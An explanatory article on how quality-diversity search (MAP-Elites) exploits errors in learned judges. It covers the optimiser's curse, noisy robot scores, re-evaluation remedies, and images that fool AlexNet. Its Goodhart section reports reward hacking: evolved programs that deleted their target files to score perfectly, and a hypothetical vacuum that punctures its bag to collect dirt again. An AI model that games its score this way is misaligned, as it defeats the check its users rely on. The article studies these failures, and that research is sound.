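# Exploitation of the quality judge in quality-diversity archives

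## What is a quality-diversity archive, and what does its judge decide?

Quality-diversity algorithms search for a collection of good items of many different kinds, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns only the best item it finds. They sort candidates by kind into the cells of an archive and keep only the highest-scoring item in each cell. Much of the early work dealt with robots, where a simulator can supply the score. For stories, poems and pictures, the score usually comes from a learned model, called the judge, which makes mistakes. An item that the judge overrates can keep a better item out of its cell. The open question is whether keeping many kinds of item spreads such mistakes through the collection or contains them.

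*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) uses the example of a portrait to explain the appeal of a collection. An optimiser that looks for the closest likeness produces one picture, while a quality-diversity search also varies the palette, brushwork and degree of abstraction to produce a range of pictures that all resemble the sitter. Such a range suits people who cannot say in advance everything they want. Engineers are often in that position, according to the survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020): they rarely build the single answer an optimiser gives them, and mostly use optimisation early in a design to look at the options. They can then choose from the set using criteria that were not part of the score, such as looks or ease of manufacture.

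### The MAP-Elites procedure

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Before the search begins, the user chooses a score and a set of descriptors, the measured features that decide which cell an item belongs to. Roughly, the score measures how well an item does the job, and the descriptors describe how it does it. For a robot, the score might be its speed and the descriptors its height and weight. The user divides each descriptor into ranges or categories, and every combination of these makes one cell. The item that currently holds a cell is its elite.

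The search starts from a batch of random items, which go into their cells. After that it repeats five steps:

1. Choose one of the elites at random.
2. Alter a copy of it, or combine it with another elite.
3. Score the new item and measure its descriptors.
4. Find the cell to which those descriptors point.
5. If the cell is empty, or if the new item scores higher than the occupant, put the new item there. Otherwise discard it.

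Write $s(x)$ for the score of item $x$ and $d(x)$ for its descriptors. At any moment the elite of a filled cell $c$ is the best-scored item that the search has so far found for it:

$$x_c = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x) \in c} s(x)$$

The fifth step contains two rules, as Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*. The rule for empty cells favours novelty and sets no minimum standard. The rule for occupied cells favours quality, but the newcomer competes only with that cell's occupant, so a middling limerick never has to beat the best sonnet in the archive.

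Some cells may still be empty when the search ends. According to Mouret and Clune, this can happen because no item with those features can exist (physics rules out some combinations of height and weight) or because the search fails to find one.

### One iteration by hand

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) built an archive of poems with 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the poems, rated each from 1 to 10, and named the genre and tone closest to each one. To alter an elite, the researchers told GPT-4 to write a new poem inspired by it in a different genre and tone.

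A smaller archive of the same design, with six cells and invented scores, is enough to follow by hand:

| | Happy | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 6 | 7 |
| Sonnet | empty | 8 |
| Limerick | 5 | empty |

Suppose the algorithm draws the dark haiku, and the language model turns it into a cheerful limerick. The judge gives the limerick a 7. The cell for happy limericks already holds a poem with a 5, so the algorithm replaces that poem with the new one. The dark haiku stays in its own cell. When a poem's offspring wins a cell of another kind, as the limerick did here, it is called goal switching. This lets both good and bad ideas spread through the archive.

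If GPT-4 had called the new limerick dark, the limerick would have entered an empty cell, even with a score of 1. If it had scored 5, it would have tied with the occupant and been rejected, because Mouret and Clune's pseudocode lets a newcomer into an occupied cell only with a strictly higher score. On a ten-point scale, this means that nothing can displace a poem with a 10, so a poem that the judge wrongly grades 10 keeps its cell for the rest of the run unless someone has the elites rescored.

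### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers usually report two numbers for an archive. Coverage is the fraction of cells that hold an item. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' scores over all filled cells. For an archive of $n$ cells, with $F$ the set of filled ones:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F|}{n}, \qquad \text{QD-score} = \sum_{c \in F} s(x_c)$$

The small archive starts with coverage of 4/6 and a QD-score of 6 + 7 + 8 + 5 = 26. When the new limerick replaces the old one, coverage stays at 4/6 and the QD-score rises to 28. In general, replacing an elite $y$ with $x'$ changes the QD-score by $s(x') - s(y)$. This difference does not include true quality, meaning whatever the user wanted the judge to measure.

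The judge might give two limericks a 7 when the first deserves a 7 and the second a 4. The second scores too high because its last line congratulates the reader on finding a masterpiece, and the judge happens to reward such lines. For simplicity, we assume the judge scored the older poems correctly.

| | Score of the new limerick | Its true quality | QD-score | Sum of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
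| Before the replacement | – | – | 26 | 26 |
| Better poem enters | 7 | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| Overrated poem enters | 7 | 4 | 28 | 25 |

The QD-score rises by two points in both cases, although the collection gets worse in the second. Coverage does not reveal the difference, because it counts a cell as filled even if the poem in it is overrated.

In the poetry experiment of Bradley and colleagues, the archive method reached a QD-score of 130 out of a possible 250 (25 cells with a top mark of 10 each). Repeatedly rewriting one seed poem scored 99, and writing 200 poems without any search scored 76. These are differences in GPT-4's marks. The poems may well differ in quality too, but confirming that requires a measure from outside the search. For their story and opinion archives, the same researchers asked people to grade a selection of elites and computed a separate "human" QD-score from those grades.

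### Why creative work needs a learned judge

Nobody has a formula for a good poem, and even the descriptors are hard to program. Bradley and colleagues remark that it would be very difficult to hand-write a reliable test for whether a story is romance or horror. Having a person read every candidate is impractical because these searches produce hundreds or thousands of them. So the researchers score candidates with a model that has learned something of human judgement from data.

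For pictures, the judge can be an image classifier, a network trained to name the object in a photograph. The score is the classifier's confidence that the picture shows a particular object, such as a starfish. The judge can also be CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to measure how well a picture matches a piece of text, which lets the user state the goal in words. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, for example, search for images of "a detective from a noir film" in a space of seven descriptors, and CLIP supplies both the score and the descriptors. For text, the judge is usually a language model. Bradley and colleagues scored stories by asking the model a yes-or-no question about the text's quality or relevance and computing the score from the probabilities of the two answers. For poems, they asked the model for a mark out of ten.

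GPT-4 gave those marks consistently. When the researchers had it rate the same poem several times, the marks differed by at most one point. This suggests that the marks vary little by chance, but it is little evidence that they are accurate, because a judge that always added three points to poems that praise themselves would also be consistent.

The judge affects later items as well as the final selection, because parents come only from the elites it selects. Plain MAP-Elites limits this influence a little by ignoring scores when it draws parents from the elites. In part of their search, Colas and colleagues instead took parents from the highest-scoring cells. Their score was a simulated robot's performance, but with a learned judge, the same design would give an overrated elite extra offspring as well as a cell in the archive.

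Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, fill one archive with computer programs and another, of 512 cells, with creative writing. A program's score depends on whether it passes its test cases. GPT-4 grades each piece of writing for coherence, fluency and relevance, and the score is a weighted sum of the three grades. On the writing tasks, the method reached a coverage of 0.52 and a QD-score of 63.3, compared with 0.37 and 44.8 for the method of Bradley and colleagues. Guo and colleagues checked their judge against 300 human annotations and found a high rank correlation, 0.84. However, a judge that ranks a broad sample well can still go wrong among the few texts it scores highest, which are the ones the archive keeps as elites.

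*DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to find hard but solvable questions for training a language model. *QD-Rec* (2026) collects recommendations, and a language model also decides whether a new entry is novel enough to admit.

### Goodhart's law and exploits

A score that stands in for something else tends to become a poor proxy once a search optimises for it. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* describes this principle and illustrates it with a story about a Soviet factory whose managers had to meet a target for the number of shoes. The number was a fair sign of productivity until it became the target, when the factory began making large numbers of tiny, useless shoes.

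A forum post, *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, repeats a story about evolved programs whose output had to match target files. After some generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but inspection showed that they were plainly broken and that one had deleted the target files. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its bag so that it can collect the same dirt again.

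This is usually called reward hacking. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) defines it as the discovery of unexpected ways to maximise the fitness function (the score) without achieving the desired objective. It adds that practitioners often deal with it by trial and error, noticing the trick, correcting the function and running the search again. A learned judge is harder to correct than a hand-written function because it mostly has no line of code to change, and its owner may not know which feature of the poem fooled it.

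An exploit is a feature that raises an item's score without raising its true quality. Random rewriting may produce one by accident, such as a self-congratulating line, and the replacement rule will keep it. A degenerate item is one of low true quality, such as visual noise or an endlessly repeated prompt, that holds a cell because its score is high. An item can contain an exploit without being degenerate. For example, a good sonnet may have a feature that inflates its score but doesn't make it a bad poem.

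Exploits occur in these archives in practice. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues list images that "fool" deep neural networks among the early applications of MAP-Elites. Bradley and colleagues suspected reward hacking in their own results because the language model's scores matched human opinion less closely for texts that scored between 0.995 and 1.

### Two rival expectations

One can reason from the procedure to opposite conclusions about what diversity does to exploitation.

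On the hopeful view, diversity limits exploitation of the judge. If a search returns a single item and that item is degenerate, the user has nothing usable. An archive makes the search keep items with other descriptors, however well the exploit scores in its own cell, so the user can look through the set and ignore the bad items. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis lean towards this view when they write that diversity is valuable for escaping the limits of "imperfect objectives", though they mention it only in passing, to motivate their method.

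The pessimistic view starts from the local competition that Colas and colleagues describe. Each cell holds its own competition under the same judge, so in an archive of 25 cells the judge can pick the wrong poem in 25 places. Some cells also have weak competition or none, so an overrated limerick that would lose to the best sonnet can still enter the archive by beating another limerick or landing in an empty cell. Ecoffet and colleagues give this view some general support. They argue that creative, diversifying search may be harder to control than search for a fixed goal, because its incentives relate only indirectly to what the designer wants. But they discuss a much wider class of systems, including biological evolution, and present the matter as a question for research.

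The damage an exploit does depends largely on how many cells it can enter. Suppose that one flattering line adds three points to any poem, whether haiku or hymn. This shared exploit would spoil one poem in a search for a single winner, but in the 25-cell archive it can spoil all 25 and add up to 75 points to the QD-score. Now suppose that the judge overrates a single word repeated two hundred times, and that GPT-4 always classifies such a text as a reflective hymn. This cell-specific exploit would win a search for a single winner, but in the archive it would take only the reflective-hymn cell and leave the other 24 to poems.

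## Why does keeping the best-scored item in each cell select the judge's errors?

A judge can be right on average and still overrate most of the items in an archive. Suppose ten happy limericks all deserve a 6, and the judge's marks for them range from 4 to 8, as often too low as too high. The cell keeps the limerick marked 8 only because the judge overrated it the most. Ordinary inaccuracy can cause this even if no poem contains a flattering last line.

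### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three alternatives are all worth zero. Each estimate is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one, so each is correct on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who relies on it will get, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

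The expected disappointment from the curse falls as the alternatives' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) replaces some of the first paper's simulation results but keeps this pattern. Likewise, in a cell, a limerick that is far better than its rivals will probably win on merit, but among near-copies the judge's error determines which one is kept.

### The winner's expected error

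A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Write the score of item $x$ as its true quality plus the judge's error:

$$s(x) = v(x) + e(x)$$

Suppose that true quality $v$ and the judge's error $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If we measure both in units of the standard deviation of true quality, $v$ has variance 1 and $e$ has variance $\sigma^2$. When $\sigma = 1$, the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does.

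The scores then have variance $1 + \sigma^2$. Let $m(n)$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for the three alternatives above. The best of $n$ scores is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{win}}] = \sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\; m(n)$$

Part of that score is error. For independent normal variables, the expected error in an item with score $s$ is the score multiplied by the error's share of the variance:

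$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\, s$$

Putting the winner's expected score into this formula gives its expected error, and the rest of the score is true quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{win}}] = \frac{\sigma^2\, m(n)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v_{\text{win}}] = \frac{m(n)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

Both quantities grow with $n$, so a longer search finds better items, but the judge also overrates them by more. The share of the winner's expected score that is error depends only on the judge. It is half when $\sigma = 1$ and four fifths when $\sigma = 2$.

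### One winner and 100 elites

Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and two searches each have a budget of 10,000 evaluations. One keeps only the best-scored item. The other divides its candidates equally among 100 cells and keeps the best-scored item in each.

| | Candidates per contest | $m(n)$ | Expected true quality of each winner | Expected error of each winner | Total error kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
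| Single winner | 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Archive of 100 cells | 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 177 |

On average, an elite is overrated by about a third less than the best-scored of all 10,000 candidates, because it was chosen from fewer candidates. But the archive keeps 100 elites, so a user who publishes the whole collection publishes a total expected error of 177. A user who takes one poem from a random cell gets an expected error of 1.77. Taking the highest-scoring elite raises that to 2.72, because the best-scored of all the candidates is always the elite of its own cell.

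Real archives do not distribute candidates this evenly across cells. In this model, the elite's expected error is zero in a cell that has received only one candidate, because there has been no selection. It rises to 1.09 after 10 candidates and 2.29 after 1,000. The elites in the busiest cells are therefore the most overrated, although they are also the best. Cells that the search has rarely visited tend to hold mediocre poems whose scores are barely inflated.

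These numbers are an illustration. The model treats the cells as isolated and every candidate as an independent draw, but in MAP-Elites, candidates descend from earlier elites, and the offspring of one cell can replace the elite in another.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the model above, this means multiplying every score by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, an elite's expected score falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which is its expected true quality, and the QD-score falls from 355 to 177. The user must know $\sigma$ to make this adjustment, which for a judge of poems would require an outside measure such as human grades.

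The adjustment corrects the total but leaves the same poems in the archive. Shrinking every score by the same factor keeps the scores in the same order, so each cell has the same winner. The winners change only if the user knows which items the judge scores less reliably and shrinks those scores more.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, selecting for high scores always favors some true quality along with the error. This may not hold if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

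Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$ when $x$ is large. About one candidate in 100 then has an error above 10, and about one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the largest true quality only from about 2.5 to 3.9. The winner of the larger search wins because of its enormous error and would have won with almost any true quality, so its expected quality is close to that of a candidate picked at random. Under normal errors, its expected quality would be 2.72.

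Dividing the same search into 100 cells gives little protection against the judge's errors. About 63 of the cells will contain at least one error above 10, which is enough to outweigh most differences in quality. The elites in these cells have smaller errors than the single winner would, but their true quality is not much better than average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a judge trained on that feedback. Developers usually add a penalty, based on KL divergence, that grows as the trained model moves away from the original. If the reward model's errors have light tails, the best policies under looser penalties can reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the tails are heavy, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward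 while being no more useful than the original model. Plain MAP-Elites has no such penalty, and the theorem does not describe it directly, but it fails for the same reason, which is that error alone raises the score.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future reward sources may differ, since heavy tails are common in real-world applications. Their measurement is mildly reassuring for archives of text, but it does not cover image classifiers or CLIP, which could have quite different tails on images unlike any photograph.

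Many judges also use a bounded scale, which limits the size of their errors. A judge that scores poems from 1 to 10 can overrate one by at most nine points. A similar failure can still occur at the top of the scale. If a certain phrase earns a 10 regardless of the rest of the poem, quality no longer affects the score of poems that contain it. The first such poem to reach a cell then stays there, because no later poem can score higher.

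The winner can even be worse than average. The model assumes that error and quality are independent, but an exploit may take up space in a poem that would otherwise hold something good. An obvious example is a text that repeats 200 times a single word the judge overrates.

### Lucky robots

Researchers have measured how archives of robot controllers select for random error. The scores in these archives come from a simulator, not a learned judge, but they still vary. The simulated robot starts each trial from a slightly different position, so the same controller can do well in one trial and badly in the next.

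Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested several algorithms on four robots, including a one-legged hopper. Each run evaluated a million controllers, each only once because computing power was limited. The highest-scoring hopper controller that MAP-Elites found had a recorded score of 2,648, above the benchmark's threshold of 2,500 for having learned to walk. When the researchers examined its behavior, they found that it hopped forward a few steps and fell down.

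To see how common this was, they compared each elite's recorded score with its mean over ten trials. The hopper elites from MAP-Elites averaged 509 points below their recorded scores. The QD-score and coverage in the same study imply a mean recorded score of about 1,470, so the shortfall was roughly a third. For a two-legged walker, the shortfall was 186 points, about half of the mean recorded score. The method of Colas and colleagues had a larger shortfall on the hopper, 631 points, but its walker elites matched their recorded scores.

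In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) treat an item's score and descriptors as distributions, which each evaluation samples once. An archive built from single evaluations may therefore give an item the wrong score and put it in the wrong cell. Such an archive is sometimes called illusory because its recorded scores and positions depend partly on luck.

Flageat and Cully check the illusory archive by building a corrected one. They evaluate every elite 512 more times, take the median score and descriptors, and enter the elites into an empty archive using those values. Some elites move to other cells, and two may now compete for the same one, so coverage can fall along with the scores. The corrected QD-score is the QD-score of this second archive. The drop from the first to the second, as a fraction of the first, is the QD-score loss:

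$$\text{QD-score loss} = \frac{\text{QD-score} - \text{corrected QD-score}}{\text{QD-score}}$$

They compared MAP-Elites with several alternatives on four simulated tasks: a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". One alternative, MAP-Elites-Random, admits controllers by the usual rule but generates them at random in every generation instead of breeding them from its elites, which removes most of the search. It still had a higher corrected QD-score than MAP-Elites on the Walker task. When re-evaluated, the controllers that MAP-Elites had kept turned out to perform poorly and to have been scored well by luck.

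MAP-Elites also had the worst QD-score loss of all the methods in the study. Flageat and Cully attribute this to how it improves existing elites. It produces many similar controllers, and eventually one of them gets a lucky trial. Smith and Winkler's result about the spread of true values fits this explanation. If all 100 candidates in a cell had the same true quality and $\sigma$ were 1, the winner's expected error would be 2.51 instead of 1.77, and its expected advantage in quality would be zero.

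MAP-Elites-Random is still not a good way to fill an archive, because both it and plain MAP-Elites had lower corrected QD-scores than the methods Flageat and Cully recommend for noisy tasks. They report the reversal between MAP-Elites-Random and MAP-Elites only for the Walker, but it shows that random error can cancel the benefit of breeding from the best-scored items.

### Judging the same item again

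The obvious remedy is to evaluate every candidate several times and use the average. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) tested this with ten evaluations per candidate, on the same four types of robot that Tjanaka and colleagues later used. Averaging gave a significantly lower QD-score loss than plain MAP-Elites on all four.

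Averaging ten evaluations of each candidate before admission uses the budget of ten candidates, and it can also hinder the search. In the 2023 study, this method did surprisingly badly and lost to plain MAP-Elites when the budget per generation was small. Flageat and Cully suspect that it rejects early controllers that are unreliable but could have served as parents of better ones. They argue for admitting diverse items first and checking them later.

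Archive-sampling re-evaluates the archive in each generation. It takes out all the stored items, evaluates each one again, updates its running averages, and puts it back according to its new averages. An item with one lucky result soon loses its advantage. Each cell also keeps a few runners-up so that it isn't left empty when its elite moves to another cell. A new item with a single lucky evaluation can still displace an elite that has had fifty. A variant called Parallel-Adaptive-sampling gives new items about as many evaluations as the items already in the archive have had.

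Deep-Grid, an older method by the same researchers, avoids repeated evaluation. Each cell holds many items instead of one, and every new item replaces a random item in its cell. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks a cell and then draws an item from it, with higher-scored items more likely to be drawn. An item with a luckily high score can therefore be a parent for a while, but its score does not protect it from replacement. Items that reliably land in the same cell gradually fill it with their descendants, and the cell's population serves as a set of repeated measurements.

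In the 2023 study, Deep-Grid did best on three of the four tasks, and the two methods that re-evaluate the archive did best on the ant, the hardest task. In the 2022 study, however, Deep-Grid's QD-score loss was close to that of plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and colleagues point out that their controllers had about 20,000 parameters but only one to four descriptors, so two controllers in the same cell could be very different, and evaluating one could reveal little about the other. Poems probably have the same problem. Two dark haiku share a genre and a tone, but scoring one is a poor substitute for scoring the other a second time.

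Extract-QD is a more recent framework that combines these ideas. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the framework separates which elites to re-examine, how to combine their evaluations, and how to order items within a cell. Its main algorithm periodically removes elites from the archive and re-evaluates them. Guo and colleagues borrow from it for their creative-writing archive. They keep three evaluations per entry, compare entries by median score, and re-evaluate a tenth of the elites in every generation.

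### Errors that recur

All of these methods work by gathering more evaluations, so they can remove only the errors that change from one evaluation to the next. The judge's error has two parts:

$$e = b + r$$

Here $b$ is the systematic error, which recurs whenever the judge scores the same item, and $r$ is the random error, which is new each time. Averaging $k$ evaluations reduces the variance of the random error to $\text{Var}(r)/k$ but leaves the variance of $b$ unchanged.

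The earlier archive of 100 cells with $\sigma = 1$ has a recorded QD-score of about 355. If half of the error variance is random and half is systematic, a corrected archive, built from hundreds of further evaluations of each elite, would lower this to about 266. The true quality of the same elites adds up to only 177. The QD-score loss would therefore be 25 per cent, although half of the original score was error.

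Re-evaluation during the search changes which items win, and the same model can show what this is worth:

| | Candidates per cell | Total evaluations | Expected error of each elite | Expected true quality of each elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation each | 100 | 10,000 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Ten evaluations each | 100 | 100,000 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| Ten evaluations each, original budget | 10 | 10,000 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
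| Unlimited evaluations | 100 | – | 1.02 | 2.05 |

With ten times the budget, repeated evaluation gives better elites with smaller errors. Most of the possible improvement comes with the first ten evaluations, and even an unlimited number leaves an expected error of 1.02. With the original budget, the elites are less overrated but also worse, because each is the best of only ten candidates. Archive-sampling reduces this loss of quality by using its extra evaluations on items already in the archive.

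The robot studies are good evidence that MAP-Elites selects random error and that repeated trials can expose it. Their corrected scores are also close to what the researchers wanted to measure, because the goal of these tasks is average performance in the simulator. For a learned judge, averaging 512 marks only gives a precise estimate of the judge's average score, which may differ from the item's quality. GPT-4's marks were already consistent in the poetry experiment of Bradley and colleagues, so repetition could remove little random error. An image classifier that always gives the same image the same confidence has no random error. Its corrected archive would be identical to the original and its QD-score loss would be zero, even if every cell held visual noise.

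Systematic errors, unlike lucky marks, can also build up over generations. A dark haiku's offspring do not inherit its lucky mark, because the judge marks each of them afresh. But a flattering last line is part of the text, so the language model may copy it into the next poem, where it earns the same extra points, and a later rewrite may make it more flattering. The model of independent draws leaves out this inheritance, so it probably understates the systematic error in an archive that has run for many generations.

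## What filled the cells when an image classifier was the judge?

When an image classifier is the judge, its errors are systematic and offspring can inherit them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a classifier to fill an archive with one picture for each of 1,000 kinds of object. The search kept finding patterns that the classifier labelled with near-certainty but that people could not recognise, rather than the recognisable starfish, baseballs and lizards the researchers had hoped for.

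### One cell for each class

The main judge was AlexNet, a neural network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. For every picture, AlexNet outputs a confidence for each class. The archive had one cell per class, and a picture's score in a cell was AlexNet's confidence in that class.

A poem could enter only one cell of the poetry archive, but here a new picture competes in all 1,000 cells and takes every cell where AlexNet's confidence in that cell's class is higher for the new picture than for the elite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search alters a copy of the baseball elite, and AlexNet gives the result 0.90 for baseball and 0.08 for ping-pong ball. If the elites of those two cells have 0.95 and 0.03, the new picture doesn't take the baseball cell but does take the ping-pong cell, even though AlexNet's best guess is a baseball.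 The first picture of a run takes every cell, so coverage is complete from the start and doesn't measure progress.

AlexNet computes its confidences with the softmax function. If $z_k(x)$ is the network's raw output for class $k$ on picture $x$, the confidence is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The 1,000 confidences for one picture always add up to 1, so no picture can score 0.99 in two cells. A picture that uses a trick to raise its scores in many classes still needs something that singles out one of them.

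The confidence depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. A picture whose output for starfish is 12 higher than its output for each of the other 999 classes gets a confidence of 99.4%, whether the outputs are all large or all small. The confidence therefore measures how much better one class fits than the others, and is a poor measure of whether the picture looks like anything at all.

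### Two ways to encode a picture

Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two encodings, or ways of storing a picture so that the algorithm can alter it. The direct encoding stores three colour values for each pixel, so a 256 by 256 picture consists of 196,608 numbers, which start as random noise. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing when the algorithm copies the picture, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations.

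The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. If it passes the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped curve, the left and right halves of the picture mirror each other. If it passes the vertical coordinate through a sine wave, the pattern repeats from top to bottom. The search alters the network's connections, weights and functions, and one change can affect the whole picture. The networks start small and gain nodes over time, so simple, regular pictures come first.

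Nguyen and colleagues had good reason to expect recognisable pictures from CPPNs, because people had already used CPPNs to evolve some on Picbreeder, a website where users chose the pictures they liked as parents for the next generation. Kenneth Stanley, who built the site with his students, was playing with it in 2007 when a picture of an alien evolved into a race car, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019). When the researchers showed Picbreeder images to AlexNet, its first guess often matched or resembled the name the breeder had chosen. In their own experiment, they used AlexNet instead of people to select the images.

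### The confidence figures

The first experiments used handwritten digits. The judge was LeNet, a small network that misclassified only 0.94% of the real digits in a standard collection called MNIST. With the pixel encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to find pictures for all ten digits that LeNet rated at 99.99% or more. These pictures looked like static rather than digits. CPPNs needed only a few generations, and their pictures had more strokes, but people couldn't read those either.

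MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the researchers suspected that LeNet had overfitted. They then tested AlexNet to see whether a much larger training set would prevent the problem.

| Judge | What it scored | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Digits, pixel encoding | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Digits, CPPN encoding | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | 1,000 classes, pixel encoding | 20,000 | 21.59% |
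| AlexNet | 1,000 classes, CPPN encoding | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| AlexNet | Real photographs | – | 60.3% |
| AlexNet | Real photographs it classified correctly | – | 86.7% |

With the pixel encoding, AlexNet was much harder to fool. Even after 20,000 generations, the median score was 21.59%, though 45 classes had pictures that scored 99% or more.

That low median may be due more to the search than to the judge. On the published schedule, the mutation rate falls so low that after generation 15,000 a copy differs from its parent, on average, in fewer than one of its 196,608 numbers. The researchers also tried gradient ascent, which uses the network's derivatives to calculate how each pixel should change. It reached 99.99% confidence for every class they tried, and the pictures were mostly unrecognisable. High-scoring pixel patterns therefore existed for more classes than random mutation could find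 in the time available.

CPPNs reached a median confidence of 88.11% in a quarter of the generations, slightly above the 86.7% median for real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Rejecting everything below 86.7% to clean up the archive would discard half of those photographs and keep more than half of the elites. The replacement rule has the same weakness, because a real photograph of a starfish classified with 87% confidence could not displace an evolved pattern classified with 99%.

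Nguyen and colleagues mention that searching for one class at a time gave the same results, but they do not show the data.

### Why distinguishing features were enough

The picture in the starfish cell had a starfish's orange and the blue of water. The baseball picture had red stitching on white, and the remote control picture had a grid of buttons. Someone who knows the class can often see which features earned the score, but would not have guessed the class from the picture.

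The judge was trained to distinguish 1,000 classes, so a picture could score well with only features that are common in one class and rare in the others. Orange on blue may be enough to separate starfish from baseballs and remote controls, in which case drawing five arms in the right places would add little to the score. In the digit experiments, pictures for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and pictures for 2 had a horizontal bar in the lower half.

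Many of the CPPN pictures repeat one pattern. This could have been a by-product of the encoding, which makes repetition easy, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and scored the pictures again. In many cases the confidence fell a little, which showed that the extra copies had been raising the score. A photograph of a fox rarely contains several pairs of ears, and a judge that had learned the overall structure of a fox should give such a picture a lower score. They conclude that these networks tend to learn local features more than the structure of whole objects. Repetition is close to a shared exploit, because it helped in many cells even though the repeated pattern differed from class to class.

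The other half of their explanation concerns pictures outside the judge's training data. A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a class $y$ given a picture $x$, by dividing the space of all possible pictures among its classes. The vast majority of these pictures resemble no photograph, so the region it assigns to starfish can be far larger than the region that real photographs of starfish occupy. A pattern deep inside the starfish region can get high confidence even if it is nowhere near a real example.

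A generative model would also estimate $p(x)$, which is how likely a picture is to occur at all:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

An orange-and-blue pattern might have a high $p(y \mid x)$ for starfish but a tiny $p(x)$, and a judge that used both could lower its confidence. The researchers could not test this because generative models of the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

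Later work on a related problem fits the explanation. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) looked for images that strongly activate a chosen neuron by searching the outputs of a generator network trained on a large collection of images. Their method can produce nearly photorealistic pictures. A recognition network still supplies the score, but the generator keeps the search closer to plausible images. The work did not use an archive, however, and the original explanation remained a hypothesis. Clune later told Nautilus that he didn't know of anyone with "a very good handle" on why the networks were so easy to fool.

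### Lizards, toy dogs and the classes that resisted

The archive filled with very different pictures. Other researchers had already found that an imperceptible change to a photograph can switch a network's label, so the archive could have filled with 1,000 nearly identical pictures, each with a slightly different invisible change. AlexNet's mean confidence was 99.12% on the images that Nguyen and colleagues selected to show this variety. Much of the variety was in how the pictures fooled AlexNet.

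Pictures for related classes were less varied. Within one run, one type of picture scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another for three breeds of small, fluffy dog. Among the digits, the pictures for 3 and 8 had similar patterns, perhaps because an 8 looks like a 3 joined to its mirror image. The researchers attribute these similarities partly to the shared ancestry of many pictures in a run.

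Another run produced a different type of picture for the same three lizards, which suggests that there is more than one way to fool AlexNet about lizards. The exploit that fills a group of related cells seems to depend on which exploit the search finds first.

Dogs and cats were an exception to the high scores. ImageNet has unusually many classes for them, and a band of 130 classes that the researchers identify as dogs and cats scored poorly even with CPPNs. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may have learned dogs and cats better because it was trained on many more photographs of them than of most other things. Another possible reason they give is that having so many similar classes makes high confidence in any one of them harder to reach. If a picture fits ten breeds of dog equally well, softmax can give each breed at most 10%, however doglike the picture is, so a picture that scores highly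 for a Japanese spaniel must not also look like a Blenheim spaniel.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and both may be true. In either case, the low scores only mean that the judge was harder to fool. The elite in a dog cell may still be a meaningless pattern when the judge's confidence is 10%.

### The same kind of archive as a creative success

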